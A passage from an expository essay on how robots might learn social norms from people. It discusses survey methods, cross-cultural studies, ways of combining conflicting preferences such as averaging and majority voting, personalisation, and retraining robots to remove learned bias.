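| People helping robots | 2.23 | 4.58 |
| People helping people | 1.58 | 4.49 |

Participants who had seen helpful robots felt almost as obliged to help a robot as to help a person. Chi and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, the idea that one should return favours. Participants who had watched people help robots were affected much less, although they had seen a more direct example of what they might do themselves.

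The wording may have mattered here too. After watching people help robots, participants gave an average rating of 4.72 when the statement was about what "a human pedestrian" should do for a robot, but 2.23 when it was about what "I" should do. The scenes also differed, with those in the second case taking place closer to the participant. Still, a company that asks only what people in general should do may overestimate what each person feels obliged to do.

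All the groups in the experiment watched videos, so it can't show how obliged people would have felt without them. It also measured only what people said, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted. But it suggests that a company could get more generous answers by starting its survey with a film about a helpful robot, much as a short text about the robot's character affected some participants in Babel and colleagues' study. The company could avoid this by asking people before showing them anything.

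Outside a survey, the same effect may be reasonable. Employees whose robot has held the door for them all year may decide that the robot deserves more consideration. It should then learn the new rate, preferably from questions asked some time after its last favour.

### Paying people to match each other

The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber proposed a way to measure norms that gives people a reason to answer carefully. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is, from very inappropriate to very appropriate. The researchers then pick one action at random and pay participants extra if their rating of it matches the most common rating among the others. This is a coordination game because participants all do best by giving the same answer but can't talk to each other.

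Someone who doesn't mind a robot pushing in at the elevator would still rate it as inappropriate if they thought most others would. The method therefore measures what people believe their community considers acceptable, which is closer to a norm than a personal preference is. The payment also discourages people from clicking at random or answering just to appear generous.

However, the payment also rewards people for hiding disagreement. Suppose that 55% of employees think pushing in is inappropriate after a one-minute delay and 45% think it is fine, and that everyone knows this. To earn the money, all of them should answer "inappropriate". The game would then show complete agreement where there was only a narrow majority. The researchers could still find roughly where the majority changes sides, for example at three minutes, by repeating the question with different delays. But a logistic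 model fitted to those answers would greatly overestimate how strongly people feel.

People may also match each other for the wrong reasons. If the question mentions that the parcel is urgent, everyone may settle on "let the robot go first" only because urgency is the most noticeable detail. If all the employees wrongly believe that their colleagues are strict about queues, they will be paid for matching answers that rest on the same mistake.

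The game therefore works best alongside an ordinary question about what respondents themselves think the robot should do. If the two answers agree, the company can be more confident that it has found a norm that people also endorse. A large difference would be a reason to find out what employees want before programming the robot. Respondents don't actually have to wait for the next elevator when they answer either question, so the company would still need to test the answers in the lobby.

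## Whose judgements should count when people disagree?

People can still disagree even when careful questions have made their answers more reliable. Suppose half the employees in an office accept up to one minute of delay to spare someone a rude act, and the other half accept up to five. A robot that uses the average, three minutes, will do what half the office considers wrong whenever the delay is between one and five minutes. If the delay is two minutes, it will wait, which the first half consider a waste of time. If the delay is four minutes, it will push in, which the second half consider rude.

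No other rate would please more people, because the two halves want opposite things throughout that range. But the average gives each half its way for two of the four disputed minutes. It also limits the size of the mistakes, because the robot never waits more than two minutes longer than the first half would accept. With the second half's rate, it could wait up to four minutes longer.

A survey that varied the delay would reveal the two groups. Everyone would want the robot to yield when the delay was under a minute, half would still want this at two, three and four minutes, and nobody would beyond five. A single logistic curve can't fit the flat stretch from two to four minutes. Individuals who keep changing their minds could also produce an even split, but here each person would give the same answer if asked again.

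### How much do people disagree?

Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots’ Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about a robot that helps around the home. They wrote 15 scenes, most of them with conflicting norms, and reported results for six. Participants rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could approve of several actions in the same scene. The average ratings differed between the countries in five scenes:

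| Scene | What the robot could do | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone approaches on the wrong side of a hallway | Keep to the right | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| | Make way to accommodate them | 5.61 | 4.64 |
| Someone asks what it thinks of an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| A fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
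| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| It lacks payment details for ordering groceries | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

The groceries scene comes closest to a choice between efficiency and manners, because looking up the details is quicker but intrudes on the owner's privacy. Both nationalities preferred the robot to ask, though the Chinese participants minded the intrusion less. Both wanted the robot to make way in the hallway and to tell only the host about the allergy. They preferred different actions only in the outfit and bathroom scenes. So a robot that learned its manners in one country would often choose correctly in the other, but it would misjudge how much people minded the alternatives.

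Some of the disagreement may not be about manners. Li and colleagues point out that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously, so the Chinese participants may have thought the guest was in less danger. The American participants were also about ten years older on average, and more of them were men. The difference between the two groups also depended on the person's relationship to the owner, which averages can hide. Chinese participants wanted tact for the owner and the owner's friends but preferred honesty for strangers, by 5.61 to 4.47. Among Americans, the relationship made no significant difference.

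People from the same country also disagreed with each other. Nationality accounted for about 4% of the variation in how people rated looking up the payment details, and 10% for the tactful answer. Even for doing nothing about the allergy, where the two countries differed most, nationality accounted for only 39%. A manufacturer that chose one setting for each country would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

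People can also agree in one part of a building and disagree in another. For *Look Further*, researchers at Woven by Toyota had 42 employees walk past a delivery robot in a mock apartment hallway. They excluded one employee who provoked the robot. The robot either kept a constant speed, slowed down or stopped when it came within 1.2 metres of the person, or moved to the side of the hallway when the person was eight metres away.

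In a straight hallway, participants rated the early move significantly safer and smoother than all three alternatives. They also rated it more polite than carrying on or slowing down, but not significantly more polite than stopping. At a blind corner, no behaviour was clearly preferred. Some participants wanted the robot to show that it had noticed them, while others preferred it to keep moving naturally.

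The early move met both wishes in the straight hallway because it was visible and smooth. It also took the robot about 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the other behaviours, and the extra room may have helped. At the corner, the robot couldn't see anyone early enough to do the same. Many participants barely noticed any difference between the behaviours there, so their scattered preferences may not show strong disagreement. A company should look for an action that suits everyone before it decides whose wishes to override.

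### Learning the average

If no such action exists, the robot can learn what people think on average. *Mind Your Manners!* (Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes, 2020) introduced a dataset for this purpose, MANNERS-DB, with 1,000 simulated living-room scenes. The scenes vary in features such as the number of people, how far away they are, and whether there is a child, an animal or music. For each scene, 15 people rated actions a robot might take there, such as vacuuming, carrying drinks or starting a conversation, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

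They then trained a program that receives 29 numbers describing a scene and predicts how appropriate each of 16 actions is. It also estimates its own uncertainty. For each rating y, the main part of the penalty that the program tries to reduce is

(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

where ŷ is the predicted rating and σ is the uncertainty. A large σ makes errors cheaper but adds to the second term, so the program gains nothing by always claiming to be unsure. Suppose ten people rate vacuuming in a scene as 5 and the other five rate it as 2. The total penalty is lowest if the program predicts the average, 4, with a σ of about 1.4. If all 15 people had rated it as 4, the prediction would be the same but σ would be close to zero.

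The robot can therefore learn that people disagree, and perhaps ask before it starts vacuuming, but it can't learn who objects. The program's predictions for new scenes had a typical error of 0.48 points, or up to 0.63 if it learned the actions in stages, as a robot might when it takes on new tasks.

Tjomsland and colleagues also report good agreement among the ratings, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.885 for actions in a marked area around the robot. This reliability score rises with the number of ratings it combines. If it combines ratings from 15 people, 0.885 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.34 between pairs of raters. The average of 15 opinions can therefore be reliable even if it predicts any one person's opinion poorly.

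### Learning each person's view

*StARS* argues that averages hide meaningful disagreement. Its program uses a method from film recommendation websites, treating people as viewers and scenes as films. If two people have agreed about many scenes, one person's rating of a new scene helps predict the other's.

The program learns numbers for each person (p), each scene (q) and each action (r). It also calculates a number from the scene's description (h), which helps when it has few ratings. In a simplified version with one number of each kind, its prediction is

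(p × q + h) × r + offsets

The offsets allow for generous raters and for scenes in which everything seems more acceptable. Suppose the action is vacuuming near a child, with q = −1, h = −0.2, r = 1 and offsets of 3.5. Someone with a p of 0.5 would rate it 2.8, while someone with a p of 2 would rate it 1.3. (All these numbers are invented, and the real program uses a longer list in place of each number except the offsets.)

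The researchers tested the program on an extended version of MANNERS-DB, using about 21 ratings from each of 444 people. Without information about individuals, the best model had a typical error of 1.26 points. With that information, the error fell to 1.09 and the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.31 to 0.57, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings, up from a tenth. The gain was much smaller on a second dataset, in which 12 people had rated a robot's navigation. The correlation there was already 0.92 and rose to 0.94.

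Some of the improvement may come from the offset for generous raters, whose effect the comparison doesn't measure separately. Knowing that someone gives high marks for everything improves predictions of their ratings without changing which action the robot should choose. The researchers also used only existing ratings, so they don't know whether anyone would be happier with a robot that acted on the predictions. Still, personalisation seems promising when the robot deals with one person at a time. In a home with one resident, it could learn whether that person wants it to knock or go straight in.

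A company with thousands of robots might not want to test a separate set of manners for every user. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups. The program assigns each person to the group whose weights best explain their answers, re-estimates each group's weights, and repeats both steps. When it re-estimates a group's weights, it also counts everyone else's answers slightly, so that small groups don't produce erratic results.

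The same idea would work for the invented office. Suppose someone says the robot should yield at delays of two and four minutes, and each minute has a weight of one in the logistic model. Someone from the five-minute group would have about a 70% chance of giving both answers, compared with 1% for someone from the one-minute group. Two answers are nearly enough to tell which group this person belongs to. In simulations with few and noisy answers, PREC served users better overall than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. The simulated machines only had to walk or run, so nobody has yet tested PREC on manners.

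### One action, several people

Personalisation doesn't resolve disagreements in a lobby. If the person at the elevator accepts one minute of delay and the customer upstairs accepts five, the robot still has to either wait or board. Bystanders and customers also see the situation differently, even when the same people take both roles.

The robot cannot rely on its owner's judgement either. In the sixth scene that Li and colleagues reported, a robot has witnessed an accident for which its owner may be responsible. Participants imagined being the owner, and they preferred a robot that gave evidence only if they told it to (5.40) over one that always told the truth (4.71). Someone injured in the accident would probably have answered differently.

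Any method for combining people's answers favours some people over others. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argues that training a program to learn a single score from many people's judgements is a problem in social choice, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A researcher who fits one model to everyone's answers has already chosen a way to combine them, perhaps without noticing.

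Suppose five people are in an office lounge that a robot has come to clean. They rate its options from 1 to 5 (invented figures):

| Person | Vacuum now | Sweep quietly | Come back later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Emma | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Averaging the five people's judgements favours sweeping, while a majority vote favours vacuuming, which three of them like best. If the robot instead protects the person it would offend most, it comes back later.

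Averaging reflects how strongly people feel, but it treats everyone's 4 as meaning the same thing. People can also sway the result by exaggerating. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each lowered their mark for sweeping by one point, its average would fall to 3.2 and the robot would vacuum.

Majority voting gives people less reason to exaggerate, because strong and mild preferences count equally. But for the same reason, David and Emma lose even though they mind vacuuming far more than the others mind sweeping. If the same five people use the lounge every day, David and Emma will lose every day. Majority voting can also make the robot's behaviour depend on a single person. In an office of 101 people divided between one-minute and five-minute rates, one person who changed sides could move the robot's rate from one minute to five, whereas the average would move by about two seconds.

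Participants in the hotel drinks experiment often looked after the less happy guest, which suggests that protecting the most offended person would suit many people when the harm is serious. For everyday manners, that rule gives too much power to whoever is hardest to please. Emma alone can keep the robot from cleaning while anyone is in the lounge, and if she minds only a little, she has no reason to admit it.

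I think sweeping is the best choice for the lounge, but that depends on why David and Emma object. If the noise only annoys them, a compromise is fair. If it triggers a migraine in either of them, the robot should treat quiet as a requirement rather than average their objection with three people's wish for a clean carpet.

### What does it mean to average?

Even averaging can give different results depending on what the researcher averages. Suppose half the office has a one-minute rate, the other half has a five-minute rate, and pushing in has a weight of 1 for everybody. A minute's delay then has a weight of 1 for the first half and 0.2 for the second. The average weight is 0.6, so the robot's rate would be 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 minutes. Averaging the rates instead would give three minutes. The choice between these calculations favours one half of the office, although both look neutral.

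*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses averaging on a large scale. Its data come from Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people judged which lives a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. The researchers estimated a set of weights for each person and then averaged the weights across people.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine what this method does to minorities. They assume two groups whose members agree among themselves, and count how often the smaller group gets its way when the groups disagree. The smaller group wins a share of these disputes that is smaller than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups' views move further apart.

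A simple case with two considerations shows why. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with both arrows the same length. The average is an arrow between them, closer to the majority's. If disputes are evenly spread, the minority wins a share of them equal to the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 25%, this is about 20% when the arrows are at right angles, but only 9% when they are 150 degrees apart, because the minority's arrow then mostly shortens the average and does less to turn it.

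Averaging rates in the invented office avoids this. If a quarter of the employees accept five minutes and the rest accept one, the average is two minutes. The minority then gets its way for one of the four disputed minutes, which matches its quarter share of the employees if delays are evenly spread. A company that has only one rate to set may therefore do better to average people's rates than their weights.

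Feffer and colleagues also considered what happens when groups misreport their preferences to gain influence. Sometimes no outcome is stable, because one group can always gain by changing its report. Whenever there is a stable outcome in which each group settles on one report, the majority wins every dispute. Employees may not be this calculating about a delivery robot, but if they learn that the company averages their answers, someone who wants three minutes has a reason to say ten.

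### Seven troubles with following norms

Even if everyone agreed, the norm they agreed on might be a bad one. Philosophers have raised seven objections to robots that follow norms:

- **Bias:** the robot follows one group's customs and offends another group.
- **Paternalism:** somebody decides for other people what is good for them.
- **Tyranny of the majority:** most people get their way at a minority's expense.
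- **Pluralistic ignorance:** people support a norm only because they wrongly believe that others do.
- **Habit:** people keep following a norm that they have decided to abandon.
- **Outdated norms:** the robot continues a practice after people have dropped it.
- **Norm change:** the robot itself alters how people behave, perhaps for the worse.

Asking the people around the robot reduces bias only if the company asks all of them. Employees might agree that a reception robot should tell visitors to uncover their faces, without considering visitors who wear a veil for religious reasons. Visitors, cleaners and night staff meet the robot too, but an email to office employees may reach none of them.

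Paternalism is a stronger objection to robots that correct people's manners than to robots that are only polite themselves. A robot that refuses to obey anyone who swears imposes somebody else's standards on its users. Waiting in turn imposes much less, though it makes a customer upstairs wait because of a norm the customer may not share.

The tyranny of the majority is a more serious objection. Majorities have supported racial segregation and opposed votes for women, and a robot that learned its manners from them would have discriminated too. Requiring a larger majority wouldn't necessarily help, since an old and unjust practice may have overwhelming support. Designers can rule out some outcomes in advance, such as serving people with certain accents last. The danger is smaller for a trade-off rate, because an office split between one minute and five can settle on something in between. It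 has no such middle course if 51% want the robot to greet people aloud and 49% want it to stay silent.

### When everyone is wrong about everyone else

Pluralistic ignorance is a particular problem for this proposal because it can affect both what people do and what they say. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many students disliked heavy drinking on campus but believed their dislike was unusual. These students drank partly to avoid standing out.

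Suppose employees always let senior managers board the elevator first, and each privately dislikes the custom but thinks colleagues approve of it. A robot that watches them will learn to give way to managers, and so will one that learns from a game that pays people for matching each other's answers. The robot's deference then looks like further evidence that everyone supports the custom.

Under Malle and colleagues' definition, the robot has learned a real norm, even though nobody likes it. A survey should therefore also ask people anonymously whether they want to keep the norm. If 80% say that colleagues expect them to let managers go first but only 20% want to keep the norm, the company should publish both figures before it programs the robot. Employees may then drop the norm themselves.

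Anonymous questions are less effective against habit, because people may not notice that they are following a norm. Employees who sincerely believe in equality might still choose a male voice for a robot that gives instructions and a female voice for one that helps. An outsider, or a comparison of how the robot treats different people, is more likely to reveal the problem than another survey of the same employees.

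### Norms that change

In early 2020, people in many countries stopped shaking hands within weeks. A robot that had learned to offer its hand would then have seemed reckless. Most norms change more slowly, so the change is harder to detect. The first person to come to work in casual clothes might be breaking the dress code or beginning to replace it, and colleagues can't tell which until they see whether others follow.

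A robot that learns continually has to decide how quickly to discount old answers. Suppose it has 200 old answers that average three minutes and 50 recent ones that average five. If it counts them all equally, its rate will be only 3.4 minutes. If it uses only the recent answers, it will keep up with changes in opinion, but a few impatient people in one bad week could change its manners. The company could let the robot detect a possible change but ask people about it before changing the rate.

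Robots can also change people's judgements. If a robot always gives way, people may stop seeing this as a courtesy and start to demand it. If it always pushes in, they may get used to stepping aside, as many pedestrians in Seoul did. The next survey would then partly measure the effects of the robot's settings, which the company could mistake for approval.

To detect such a loop, the company could survey people before the robot arrives and again later, both in its building and in a similar one without a robot. If both groups have moved from three minutes to two, the robot probably didn't cause the change. If only the people with a robot have moved, the company would have to ask them why, because they may have learned from experience that pushing in is harmless, or they may have given up complaining.

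A robot with fixed manners can also change people's habits, and it won't detect the change. Learning makes outdated norms easier to correct, but it can also lead the robot and the people around it to change each other's behaviour in ways that nobody chose.

### Can a robot unlearn a bad norm?

A reply to all seven objections is that people can review what a robot has learned and make it learn again. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, propose a way to do this for robots that learn to move around people by imitating them. They argue that imitation does not guarantee fairness, because people sometimes discriminate.

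Their main example is a navigation model by other researchers that sets the size of each person's private zone partly by gender. Under its rules, the robot could never interact with women at close range. A guide robot in a shopping mall would keep further away from female customers and might lose contact with them. Hurtado and colleagues argue that even if women prefer more distance from other people, they may not want it from a robot.

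In their framework, the robot first learns from demonstrations and social rules, then records its behaviour, including its distances, speeds and collisions. A program groups these records into clusters of similar behaviour and checks whether any cluster is closely related to a protected characteristic, such as gender, age or race. If the relationship exceeds a chosen threshold, the program lowers the robot's reward for that behaviour and retrains the robot.

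For example, suppose the robot at the elevator has met 200 men and 200 women in similar circumstances, and has pushed past 40 of the men and 80 of the women. Women make up two thirds of the "pushed past" cluster, but only half of the people the robot met. The program would raise an alarm if the threshold were 60%.

Hurtado and colleagues illustrate the framework with case studies but do not report testing it on a working robot. *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (2023) criticises earlier research on robot bias for neglecting how people feel. It uses studies with people to link a robot's behaviour to their reactions, and a trained model to detect bias. This could help catch slights, such as those in tone of voice, that don't show up in distances or speeds.

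Relearning works best when bias, majority opinion or habit leads the robot to treat some groups worse than others. It does little about a norm that inconveniences everyone equally, such as a greeting ritual that nobody enjoys, because no group stands out in the records. Relearning also requires the robot to know or guess people's gender, age or race. Hurtado and colleagues acknowledge that this information is rarely available and suggest that unusual clusters could prompt a closer look when it is missing. A person would then have to work out what the people in a cluster had in common.

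Somebody must also decide which differences in treatment are justified. Hurtado and colleagues accept that a robot may change its speed because someone is older, but not because of their race. If the robot always lets wheelchair users board first, disability and priority will be strongly correlated in its records. A program that penalised every such correlation would train the robot to drop a courtesy that most people would want to keep.
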